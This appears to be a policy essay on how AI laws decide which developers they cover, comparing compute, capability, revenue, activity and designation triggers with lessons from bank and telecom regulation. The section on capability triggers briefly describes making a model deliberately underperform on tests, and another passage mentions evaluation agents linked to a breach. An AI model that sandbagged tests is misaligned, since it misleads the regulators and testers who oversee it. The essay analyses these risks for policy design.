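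AI companies may be designated next. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers that matter most to finance. After the first designations, the committee added that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). Such a designation would address only part of the problem. Its purpose is to keep services running, so the test would be how badly banks would suffer if a model became unavailable. That test could miss a model that almost no bank uses but that is extremely dangerous in other ways.

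The British case also shows that designation can be slow. HM Treasury (2024) records that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been watching cloud providers since 2018 and concluded in 2021 that they needed more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the system took effect in January 2025, as HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* notes. The first designations came five years after the committee's conclusion, although all four companies had been obvious candidates from the start.

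### Slow, captured or punitive

Five years would be a very long time in AI. So would the 17 months the Council spent reviewing MetLife after notifying it, since a frontier developer can release several models in that time. Careful reviews also take staff, and an authority that could finish five a year would need seven years to examine 35 developers.

Capture is a different risk, in which the authority comes to serve the companies it oversees. The authority depends on those companies for information and often for recruits. It would depend on them more in AI than in insurance, because few people outside the leading developers understand the newest models. The Council's history doesn't prove capture, because its reversals follow elections at least as closely as they follow the industry's wishes. But the result for the public can be much the same if a company is released from designation without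 having become safer.

The fear that authorities will use designation to punish companies has more recent support. Atkins warned in December 2025 that designation could become "a weapon" against companies that resist an official agenda. The next year, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defense contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

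The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk for a military that depended on them.

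On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (petition summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

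The Pentagon's power is a procurement tool that Congress wrote to protect the government from unreliable or compromised suppliers. The dispute was about whether the military could depend on Claude, not how much harm the model might do to the public, so the case is poor evidence about how a safety regulator would behave. It is better evidence of what can happen when an official may designate a company without hearing from it first. Anthropic was arguing for stricter limits on the use of its models, and an AI developer that saw the outcome might hesitate to disagree with any authority that could designate it.

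### Rules for the authority

Defenders of designation can answer these objections by binding the authority in advance. Published criteria let a company predict roughly where it stands. They also let a judge hold the authority to its own rules, as Collyer did when she compared the Council's decision with its guidance. Written reasons help a judge review the decision too. Collyer could identify the missing loss estimates only because the Council had explained its decision at length.

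Deadlines help only if they start early enough. Dodd-Frank limits the time between a proposed designation and the final vote, and for MetLife that stage took three and a half months. The 14 months before the proposal had no statutory limit. An AI law could count the time from when the authority opens a review, as the Digital Markets Act counts it from when a company notifies the Commission.

In an emergency, Dodd-Frank lets the Council designate a company by a two-thirds vote before hearing from it, but the Council must notify the company within 24 hours. A similar power would suit a model found to be dangerous shortly before release, provided the designation lapsed unless the authority confirmed it after a prompt hearing.

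Court review is the hardest of these safeguards to get right. If judges demand precise forecasts, as Collyer came close to doing, an authority may be unable to act against unprecedented dangers, and acting against them was the main reason for choosing designation. If judges defer whenever the government cites national security, as those in Washington largely did, the company has little protection. An AI law could reduce the problem by stating what the authority has to prove. For example, it might require credible evidence that a model could cause severe harm, but not an estimate of how likely that harm is. It might also guarantee the company a hearing even when some of the evidence is secret.

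## The case for covering companies or activities

Compute and capability triggers are both based on a model, but a developer can also cause harm in ways that have little to do with any one model. Some researchers would therefore base the trigger on the company instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is the fullest proposal for an entity-based trigger, which depends on a feature of the company, such as its research spending. An activity test depends instead on what a company does. The Financial Stability Oversight Council put activities ahead of named companies in its 2019 guidance, and American telecom law has used an activity test for decades.

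### Risks that no single model contains

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, and Dean Ball, who joined the White House's science office after co-writing the paper, describe several risks of this kind. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. It might fail to vet a new employee who turns out to be a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal controls meant to prevent such failures. A law that governs only how the company handles its models would not cover these risks.

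Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a developer's best model is a skilled autonomous agent that knows no dangerous biology, while a weaker model has that knowledge. Testers who examine each model alone could pass both, even though anyone who connected them would have a much more dangerous system. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each was trained with too little compute to cross a threshold.

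A company can also run a model internally without releasing it, for example to trade on financial markets. The danger then depends partly on the staff and other systems that work with the model. Brundage and colleagues apply the same view to audits, warning against judging a whole company from a test of one component. Ball and Ramakrishnan also co-wrote that report, along with many others, so it is not independent support.

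Covering the company also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers often fine-tune models, combine them and build software around them. If a law required a report on each new model, developers would have to report constantly if every small change counted, but a series of small changes could add up unreported if only large ones did. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capability it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious new risk.

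Supporters of covering companies compare AI developers to banks and insurers. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, which works because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if its controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which the developer no longer controls after release.

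These arguments support broad duties more strongly than they support an entity-based trigger. A law can use a single model to decide which company to cover, then regulate everything that company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step, and New York's compute-based law already does this in part by requiring large developers to report on risks from internal use. Replacing the compute threshold with a spending threshold would be justified only if spending identified the right companies better than compute does.

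### A billion dollars a year

The sample law in the paper covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It counts only work on models trained on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning or adaptability across many tasks. This leaves out specialised systems, such as those that recognise faces or process insurance claims. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration. They thought five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

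The words "plans to spend" bring in new entrants. A start-up that raises $3 billion and budgets $1.5 billion for its first year would come under the law at once. Under the state laws' $500 million revenue tier, which is based on the previous year's sales, the same start-up could avoid the heavier duties until its products had sold well. But a plan is weaker evidence than a set of accounts, so a regulator would need to see the budget the board approved, the contracts for chips and what the company told its investors. A company that planned to spend $900 million but spent $1.1 billion would have no duties under the law until the following January.

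A spending trigger has two advantages over the measures it would replace. It doesn't depend on which technique is driving progress, because money spent on better inference or reinforcement learning counts as much as money spent on larger training runs. It also gives companies no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, whereas under a capability trigger, a developer that never tests for a danger may never fall under the law.

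Research spending can be hard to measure. Suppose a company buys $4 billion of chips that will last four years, and uses them for research 30% of the time. If the law counts the cost at purchase, the company has spent $1.2 billion on research and is above the threshold. If the law spreads the cost over the life of the chips, the figure is $300 million a year. The sample wording doesn't specify which method applies or whether safety research counts. If safety research does count, a company just below the threshold has a reason to do less of it.

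A small, capable laboratory is the hardest case for this trigger. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for a final training run of 10^26 operations, a laboratory with $400 million a year could pay for one and have $330 million left for staff and experiments. If it also found a more efficient method, it might match the leaders while staying well below $1 billion. California's law would at least impose its basic duties on this laboratory because of the compute, while the sample law would impose none.

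Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that entity-based rules may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they "do not have any very good answer" for the remaining risks. They still think a law would need to cover the largest developers, whose models would be the first to show new kinds of danger. That is a good reason to cover those companies, but it doesn't justify leaving the laboratory out. Lawmakers could lower the figure, as the Michigan bill does with its $100 million threshold, but they would then cover more companies that pose little danger.

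A conglomerate presents the opposite problem. An electronics group might spend $20 billion a year on research, including $150 million on a general-purpose chatbot. A test based on revenue, headcount or total research spending would cover the group. The sample law is clearly better than these cruder tests because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI, and so would not cover it. But if the group spent $1.2 billion on a chatbot that was still two years behind the best, the law would cover it needlessly. The burden on the group would be small, but the regulator would waste time on it.

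The result is much less clear if the group trains no models from scratch but has fifty divisions adapting other developers' models for customer service, design and translation. Someone would have to decide whether that work is "intended to develop or train" an advanced model. If it is, a large bank could exceed the billion-dollar threshold without doing anything that would worry a safety regulator. So even an entity-based trigger depends on the definition of an activity, and the history of American broadband shows how unstable such definitions can be.

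### How American broadband kept changing category

US telecom law sorts services into two categories. A "telecommunications service" carries information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. The standard example is a telephone call. An "information service" lets users do more with information, such as store, process or retrieve it. A company that provides a telecommunications service is a common carrier. It must charge reasonable and non-discriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to its network and contribute to a fund that supports universal access. These duties don't apply to information services.

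The law treats a company as a common carrier "only to the extent" that it provides telecommunications services. A telephone company that also hosts websites therefore has common-carrier duties for its calls but not for its hosting. This precision is the main attraction of an activity test, because an entity-based trigger would cover the whole company.

The distinction goes back to 1980, when the FCC separated basic telephone service from computer services offered over telephone lines. Congress wrote a version of it into law in 1996. At the time, people usually reached the internet by dialling an access provider over another company's telephone line, so each company fitted one category. Cable companies then began selling the line and internet access together. In 2002 the FCC classified the bundle as a single information service, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2005.

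The classification became a political issue because of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow particular websites. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers, so the FCC had to reclassify broadband before it could impose them.

| Year | Who decided | Category of broadband |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC under President Bush (cable only) | Information service |
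| 2015 | FCC under President Obama | Telecommunications service |
| 2018 | FCC under President Trump | Information service |
| 2024 | FCC under President Biden | Telecommunications service |
| 2025 | Federal appeals court | Information service |

Another appeals court had upheld both the 2015 decision and the contradictory 2018 one, because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024, so the three Sixth Circuit judges who decided *In re MCP No. 185* on January 2, 2025, could choose the reading they thought best.

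The FCC argued that a broadband company is only a conduit, and that websites such as Netflix provide the information. The court replied that the test in the statute is whether a company offers the "capability" to retrieve information, and a broadband connection lets a customer retrieve a film from Netflix's servers. The FCC objected that a telephone line would then be an information service too, because a caller gets information from the person at the other end. The court answered that a telephone company only transmits what the speaker creates and does not give access to stored information. The distinction is coherent, but it has little to do with whether a broadband company can harm its customers by blocking websites.

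After the ruling, the FCC generally has no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports that state net neutrality laws remain in effect.

Broadband companies' federal duties thus changed with their legal label, while the service they sold stayed much the same. Each new administration changed the label until a court settled it. This happened partly because Congress had based its categories on older technology, and partly because a single label carried a large package of duties, which gave both sides good reason to fight over it. The FCC tried to lower the stakes in 2024 by waiving most of the package, but it still lost. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a search engine has a similar cause. An American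 AI regulator also could no longer count on judges to accept its reading of a vague definition.

### How Europe drops markets from its list

European telecom law depends less on labels. National regulators ask, one market at a time, whether any company has "significant market power". Article 63 of the EU's telecom code, *Undertakings with significant market power*, defines this as economic strength that lets a company act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers. The regulator can then, for example, make that company open its network to rivals, and can control the price it charges them.

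Regulators examine only some markets. The European Commission publishes a list of those that probably need regulation, using three criteria. Barriers to entry must be high and lasting, the market must show no tendency towards effective competition, and competition law alone must be unable to fix the problem. A national regulator can add an unlisted market that meets all three.

The European Commission predicted in its *Commission Recommendation 2003/311 Memorandum* (2003) that the list of markets would shrink as competition grew, and it did. Aphaia, a consultancy, counts 18 markets in 2003, seven in 2007 and four in 2014. The Commission's *Commission updated the Recommendation on Relevant Markets* (2020) leaves two, both for wholesale network access. One supports household broadband and the other is for dedicated business lines.

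Regulation has shrunk less than the number of listed markets has. BEREC (2025), the body of European telecom regulators, reported that 13 EU countries still regulated at least part of one market the Commission had dropped in 2020. Two more markets, for connecting calls to another company's customers, left the list only because the EU had capped their prices directly. Two markets remain on the list, and the one behind household broadband still had a dominant company in 22 of the 27 EU countries. But in 11 of those countries, regulators had limited the rules to particular areas, usually leaving out places where rivals had built their own networks. A trigger that regulators can narrow in this way is more useful than one that lawmakers can only keep or repeal.

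Coverage also has to be able to grow again. Romania's regulator had not regulated the wholesale broadband market since 2015 because the market was competitive. DIGI, a challenger, then built fibre almost everywhere and overtook the former monopoly. DIGI now has 97% of the market in one of the areas the regulator studied (BEREC, 2026). The regulator proposed regulating the market again, but in February 2026 the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation because it doubted that the plan was compatible with EU law.

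In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the telecom code with a Digital Networks Act, which would keep the market-power test but make the Commission's list of markets optional. In a position paper, BEREC (2026) warned that an empty list would force national regulators to prove all three criteria every time, making regulation harder to justify even where a monopoly remains. The International Bar Association's *The Digital Network Act proposal* likens the list to an on/off switch for the whole system. In late October, when the proposal was still before the European Parliament, *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* (Stecher, 2026) criticised the lead negotiator's draft for extending telecom duties to new companies.

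Speed is the main obstacle to copying this approach for AI. The proposed act would give regulators one year to analyse a market, but BEREC says the work usually takes two to three years. Regulators have to collect data, define the market, look for a dominant company, design remedies and consult the industry. The three criteria would transfer more easily. A legislature could keep an AI activity on its list only while it posed a lasting danger that competition or ordinary caution was unlikely to remove and that existing law could not deal with.

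### Which AI activities a law could name

An activity test can easily cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of House Bill 1709, which Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required an impact assessment for AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined decisions so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. For frontier AI, lawmakers would do better to name a few specific acts.

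| Activity | What the definition must settle | Evidence a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a set scale | Whether to count each model separately or all training in a year | Chip-hours, cloud bills and training logs |
| Deploying models internally | When a test becomes use, and which permissions make it risky | Access logs, the permissions each model has and incident reports |
| Automating AI research | How much of the work AI must do, and how to measure it | Records of who or what chose and ran each experiment |
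| Offering cyber tools | Whether the product's purpose matters, or what it can do | Product documents, customer records and tests of the tool |

A law that covers the activity of training above a set scale can add up a company's training runs, while a compute trigger applied to models counts each model separately. A developer that trains five models in a year with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each uses 2 × 10^26 in total, but no single model reaches a threshold of 10^26. A threshold on the annual total would cover that developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a problem for both ways of counting. If future models keep learning while customers use them, training never ends, and the definition might have to include all the compute that runs the model.

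It would be better to define internal deployment by what the model can access and do than by the company's reason for running it. The definition might cover any unreleased model that can use the open internet, change the company's own code or act for more than a day without human approval, and a regulator could check each of these conditions against a log. There is a case for exempting testing, since nobody can assess a model without running it. However, that exemption would have excluded one of the clearest examples of the danger, because the agents that OpenAI researchers linked to the Hugging Face breach were involved in an evaluation.

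Some bills in Congress would also cover automated AI research, which is harder to define because a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code is already automating a little of it. Counting the tasks that AI performs can give a badly misleading picture of how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI takes over 80% of one company's research tasks, but those tasks used to take only 40% of the time. Even if AI does them instantly, the other tasks still take 60% of the original time, so research goes at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. At another company, AI takes over only 30% of the tasks, but they used to take 75% of the time, so research could go up to four times as fast. A law about the pace of progress should therefore measure time saved, or the speed-up itself, as METR tried to do at Anthropic.

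An activity test would also avoid a problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about compute thresholds. A large model that the law covers might discover a more efficient design, and the developer might then use that design to train a powerful model below the threshold. Under a compute trigger, lawmakers have to decide whether the law covers the second model too, and what happens if human researchers contributed to the discovery. If the law covers automated research, the developer already has legal duties at the time of the discovery.

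Much of the evidence for these tests exists only inside the company. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors typically cannot see which AI systems a developer uses internally. A regulator might therefore need a company's logs to establish that the law covers it, but have no right to see them until that is established. The simplest solution is to require every developer above some modest size to declare each year which listed activities it carries out, and to penalize false answers. Without this requirement, the law would be open to the "null compliance" that the California Report described.

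Cyber tools are different because the company sells them openly, so a regulator can at least find the product. But security firms use the same software to find weaknesses in a client's network that criminals use to break in. A definition based on purpose would cover a five-person company that sells an automated hacking tool, even though the company is probably too small to meet any compute, revenue or user threshold. It would miss a general chatbot that hacks just as well but that its developer advertises for writing emails. A definition based on what the product can do would cover the chatbot, but someone would have to test it, and the trigger would then be capability rather than activity.

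## How easily each trigger can be gamed

A developer might advertise a chatbot for writing emails because customers want help with emails, or because the law covers only products sold for hacking. The advertisement looks the same in both cases, so to judge the motive an outsider has to ask what the developer would gain by avoiding the law. Companies game a trigger when avoiding it costs less than complying and doesn't disrupt their business. The best evidence of when this happens comes from banks, because they report their size every quarter and many of their duties begin at a fixed size.

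### Banks that stay small

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 subjected banks with more than $10 billion in assets to several new rules, including annual stress tests (simulations of a severe downturn) and a cap on the fees they charge shops for debit card payments. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at banks with assets between $9 billion and $11 billion. The share of their quarterly asset figures that fell below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five years or so before the act to about three-quarters afterwards.

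The clustering of banks just below the regulatory thresholds does not seem to come from a preference for round numbers. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found no cluster just below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no duties begin, and none at $10 billion before the act. The clusters also shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

They then used the size of the cluster to estimate what the rules cost. In their model, a bank grows by paying savers higher interest, so its last few loans earn very little and it can give them up cheaply. If a bank's natural size is r times the threshold, shrinking to the threshold costs it this share of its profit:

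loss = 1 − (1 + ln r) ÷ r

| Natural size | Profit lost by shrinking to $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | 0.1% |
| $11 billion | 0.4% |
| $12 billion | 1.5% |
| $20 billion | 15% |

Alvero and colleagues estimate that complying costs a bank 0.41% of annual profit, or roughly $660,000 for a $10 billion bank with average profits. A bank therefore gains by shrinking below $10 billion only if its size would otherwise be less than about $11 billion. At the act's second threshold, $50 billion, the additional duties cost another 0.11% of profit, and a bank gains by shrinking only if its size would otherwise be less than about $52 billion. Banks report far higher costs in surveys, but the economists suspect that banks inflate those figures to win lighter rules.

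Few banks that approach $10 billion in assets stay below that threshold for good. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion and then crossed it quickly by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, counted 61 banks that crossed the threshold between 2010 and 2024. The 57 that remained below $50 billion had median growth of 9.9% a year, or 4.6% without mergers, compared with 4.9% and 4.3% for banks that never crossed.

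A merger spreads the fixed cost of compliance over more assets, which could explain this pattern. But a bank that merges is more likely to cross any asset threshold, so the growth rates alone do not show that this threshold caused the mergers. The earlier study is better evidence because it compared banks near the threshold with other banks, before and after the act.

Little of this made the financial system safer. A bank that keeps its assets at $9.9 billion is smaller, but hardly less dangerous, than it would be at $10.5 billion. Its customers may also be worse off. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their lending more slowly, although Ballew and colleagues found that they cut investments instead of loans. Banks that crossed the thresholds by merging were not gaming the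 trigger, since they accepted the duties, but they bought larger and riskier targets than before.

An older threshold, in bank regulation, did clearer harm. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods, and a 1995 reform made its examinations stricter for banks with more than $250 million in assets. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study that found banks clustering below that threshold from 1996 to 2004 but not from 1986 to 1993. The study also found that banks near the threshold rejected more loan applications in the areas the act was meant to help.

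### Banks that shrink for a few days

The score that determines how much extra capital the largest global banks must hold has been easier to game, because much of it depends on a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. A bank can cut its activity shortly before that day and restore it afterwards, which regulators call window-dressing.

Some of the year-end fall in banks' activity has innocent causes, such as the holidays. To separate these from gaming, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses quarterly data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. It compares banks whose scores were close to the next capital band, which had the most to gain from a lower score, with banks further away. The two groups behaved similarly until the capital requirement began in 2016. After that, the banks close to the next band cut their derivatives much more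 sharply at year-end. The economists attribute to the scoring system a fall of about €30 trillion in the face value of derivatives, which is around 5% of the world total and half of the year-end dip. They saw a similar pattern in repos (short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities), but were less sure of it.

Derivatives make up only a fifteenth of the score, but a bank can still lower its capital requirement by cutting them. Suppose a bank has 10% of all the derivatives in the sample, which earns it 1,000 points on that indicator and adds 67 to its total score. If it cuts them by a fifth, its total falls by about 13 points, for example from 235 to 222. That moves it below the line at 230 and lowers its capital requirement by 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. An earlier study of EU banks, summarised by Naylor and colleagues, estimated that window-dressing reduced the capital requirements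 of up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, three of which escaped designation entirely. Because the score measures each bank's share of the total, banks that cannot shrink so easily look more important than they are.

The banking industry disputes the evidence of window dressing. ISDA's *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), which two other financial associations signed, argues that the concern lacks robust evidence. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* challenges the findings on American banks. The criticism has some merit against the earlier studies, which could not rule out other rules based on year-end figures as the cause. It is much weaker against a comparison of banks near a threshold with banks far from it, because those other rules apply to both groups.

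The remedy is to use averages. The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”* reports that the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year, and saw benefits in averaging daily figures. A bank that cuts its derivatives by 20% for the last five of 250 trading days lowers its daily average by 0.4%. To lower the average by 20%, it would have to keep its derivatives 20% lower all year, which would be a real reduction.

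Evidence from a related rule suggests that averaging reduces gaming. EU banks could calculate their borrowing ratios from quarter-end figures, and research that Naylor and colleagues cite found that they withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks in places that required daily averages. The Committee published its final amendments against window-dressing on October 16, 2026 (Bank for International Settlements, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026). It is too early to know how banks will respond.

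### Broadcasters that run stations they do not own

American broadcasters have used sharing agreements to avoid ownership limits without shrinking. Besides the national cap, the FCC limits how many television stations one company may own in a local market. Under a sharing agreement, a separate company holds a station's licence while a larger broadcaster sells the station's advertising, produces its news or supplies much of its staff.

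In 1999 the FCC began counting a broadcaster as an owner of another station in its market if it supplied more than 15% of that station's programming. Broadcasters could still sell another station's advertising without counting as its owner, and many did. The FCC extended the 15% limit to advertising time in 2014. A court struck down the extension in 2016, the FCC adopted it again the same year, and a new FCC majority repealed it in 2017.

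The FCC can also consider who controls a station, not just who owns it on paper. In March 2024 it proposed fines of about $1.2 million for Nexstar and $600,000 for Mission Broadcasting after concluding that Nexstar apparently controlled WPIX, a New York station Mission owned. Counting WPIX would have put Nexstar over the national cap. Nexstar disputed the finding. It could easily have afforded the fine, which was about 0.02% of its annual revenue.

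Ownership limits exist partly to give viewers independent sources of news. If one newsroom produces the bulletins for two stations, having separate legal owners adds little independence. Broadcasters reply that stations can't afford local news without sharing costs, which is probably true of some. This evidence comes from individual cases, so it is a much weaker guide than the bank studies to how common gaming is. But it shows that an ownership rule can miss a company that exercises the same control by contract.

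### Have AI developers done the same?

Nobody appears to have documented an AI developer deliberately staying below a legal threshold. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the laws are new and many developers don't publish their training compute. Avoidance would also be hard to detect statistically, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas Alvero and colleagues had about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks. Suppose six of eight developers near a threshold were just below it, the same three-quarters as among the banks. If each were equally likely to be on either side, six or more would be below it by chance about one time in seven.

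A regulator could more easily spot clusters just below a threshold if developers well below it also had to report their figures. The EU is better placed to do this than the American states because its documentation duties start at 10^23 FLOP. Until such data exist, the best way to judge the risk of gaming is to consider what a developer would have to give up for each kind of avoidance.

### Compute: a small cut is cheap

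A developer can stay below a compute threshold by training a smaller model, shifting work to computation that the law does not count, or dividing the work among several companies. A smaller model would be weaker. In 2020 OpenAI researchers estimated that a language model's error is proportional to compute^(−0.05). By that formula, a developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but stopped at a threshold of 10^26 would have an error only 0.5% higher. One that planned to use 10^27 and stopped at the same threshold would have an error 12% higher, a serious handicap against competitors.

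The developer just above the threshold is therefore in the same position as the $10.5 billion bank. If it expects $1 billion in sales from the model and compliance costs $5 million, stopping training early pays as long as releasing a slightly weaker model reduces those sales by less than 0.5%. The model would be hardly any safer. But a company at the frontier could not stay competitive by stopping early.

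A developer gives up less by shifting training compute to another stage or company than by cutting it, because the model need not get weaker. The remedy is to count compute cumulatively, across every stage of training and every company involved. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's broader count closes much of this gap, but when a model is distilled from a larger one, it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Its one-third rule also misses some very large modifications.

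Cumulative counting also depends on honest figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' records provide a partial check, because each company sees only its own customers. Classifiers that use signs such as power consumption and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to hide what they are doing.

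Some chips already count operations, but their owners could interfere with the counters. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant counters, which would then take another four years to become common enough. For now, regulators have to rely mainly on inspections, penalties for false reports and employees willing to speak up.

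### Capability: a low score can cost nothing

A developer can avoid a capability trigger by removing the dangerous skill, which is what the law is meant to achieve. That may cost the developer sales, because the skill that finds flaws in a hospital's software also helps an honest programmer repair them. It is cheaper to manipulate the measurement, for example by choosing easy tests, testing half-heartedly or submitting a different version from the one customers will use. A developer could also make a model deliberately underperform on a test, which would lower its score without making it less dangerous. All of these manipulations would let the developer sell a model with its full abilities.

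Capability tests are harder to game when independent testers keep their tasks unpublished. Testers should also test the version that customers receive, and test it again without notice after release. Experience with cars supports this approach. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests for years before independent researchers measured their exhaust on the road and found higher emissions. The federal cyber benchmark is independent and secret, but a developer that fears the result can decline to submit its model.

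### Users and revenue: the size of the business

The provider of a consumer chatbot cannot shed most of its users without losing most of its business. OpenAI's published count for ChatGPT's search feature is about four times the DSA threshold of 45 million, and no plausible change in counting method would bring it below that. The counting method matters more for services near the threshold, as Zalando's dispute over who counts as a user showed. A company might also try to stay below the threshold by splitting one product into several apps or supplying its model through other companies' services.

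To make a reach trigger harder to game, the regulator should set a common method for counting users and count services that are essentially the same product together. The method should use averages, as the DSA does, so that a brief dip in users doesn't take a service below the threshold. The regulator also has to keep the method up to date, since American broadcasters could easily exceed the 39% national audience cap while the FCC kept the UHF discount. Outsiders can estimate user numbers, so a company takes a greater risk by reporting a false user count than a false compute figure.

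Revenue is also hard to hide, because companies have auditors and investors. A developer expecting $510 million in revenue could perhaps delay $11 million of sales until January and avoid California's heavier duties for a year. But those sales would count toward the next year's revenue, so a growing company would have to delay more each year.

Splitting the business is a more lasting way to avoid a revenue trigger. One company could train the model and another could sell it, with separate accounts. The state laws address this by counting affiliates' revenue together, much as the $10 billion bank threshold applies to a whole banking group. But if "affiliate" means only companies with a common owner, two companies linked by an exclusive contract might still count separately. The FCC's experience suggests defining affiliates by who makes the decisions and who receives the money. A trigger based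 on research spending needs the same definition, along with fixed accounting rules for costs such as chips.

### Activities and designation

Under an activity test, a developer can keep doing the same thing and describe it differently. It might call internal use of a model an evaluation, or a hacking tool a general assistant. This is very easy if the law relies on labels, and much harder if it relies on facts recorded in logs, such as whether a model can act on the open internet. The regulator would need access to those logs even if developers filed annual declarations.

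Designation has no fixed line to stay below, which discourages cosmetic changes. Naylor and colleagues noticed that banks just above a capital band did much less window-dressing than those just below it. They suggest these banks may have expected supervisors to use their judgment to move them back up. An authority with the power to designate can likewise ignore a reorganisation that changes nothing important.

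The company can still try to change the authority's mind. Lobbying and lawsuits cost far less than shrinking the business, and neither makes a model safer. GE Capital had to sell most of its business to lose its designation, but Prudential grew and the Council released it anyway. The best protection is to make the authority explain in writing which danger led to a designation and what has since reduced it, so that a court, a legislature or the press can tell a real change from successful lobbying or litigation. The authority shouldn't promise release at an exact number, though, because companies would arrange their business around it, as the banks did.

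The ranking below assumes that each law includes the rule that best counters gaming, and it gives the most weight to what a leading developer would lose by escaping oversight. It covers only gaming, so a high rank does not mean that the trigger identifies the most dangerous companies.

| Rank (1 = hardest to game) | Trigger | Rule that answers gaming | Grounds for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Users | Common counting method, with averages and similar services combined | Losing users means losing business, and outsiders can estimate the count |
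| 2 | Training compute | Cumulative counting across stages and companies | A large cut produces a much weaker model, but outsiders cannot easily check the figures and some compute may go uncounted |
| 3 | Revenue or spending | Grouping of affiliates by control as well as ownership | Auditors check the accounts, but contracts between separate companies can hide a single business |
| 4 | Designation | Published, reasoned decisions | There is no line to stay below, but lobbying or a lawsuit can succeed without any reduction in risk |
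| 5 | Activity | Definitions based on logged facts, with penalties for false declarations | A new description costs little, and most of the evidence is inside the company |
| 6 | Capability | Independent, unpublished tests of the released model | A low score need not affect what the developer sells, and testers cannot be sure they have found every ability |

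## What each trigger misses

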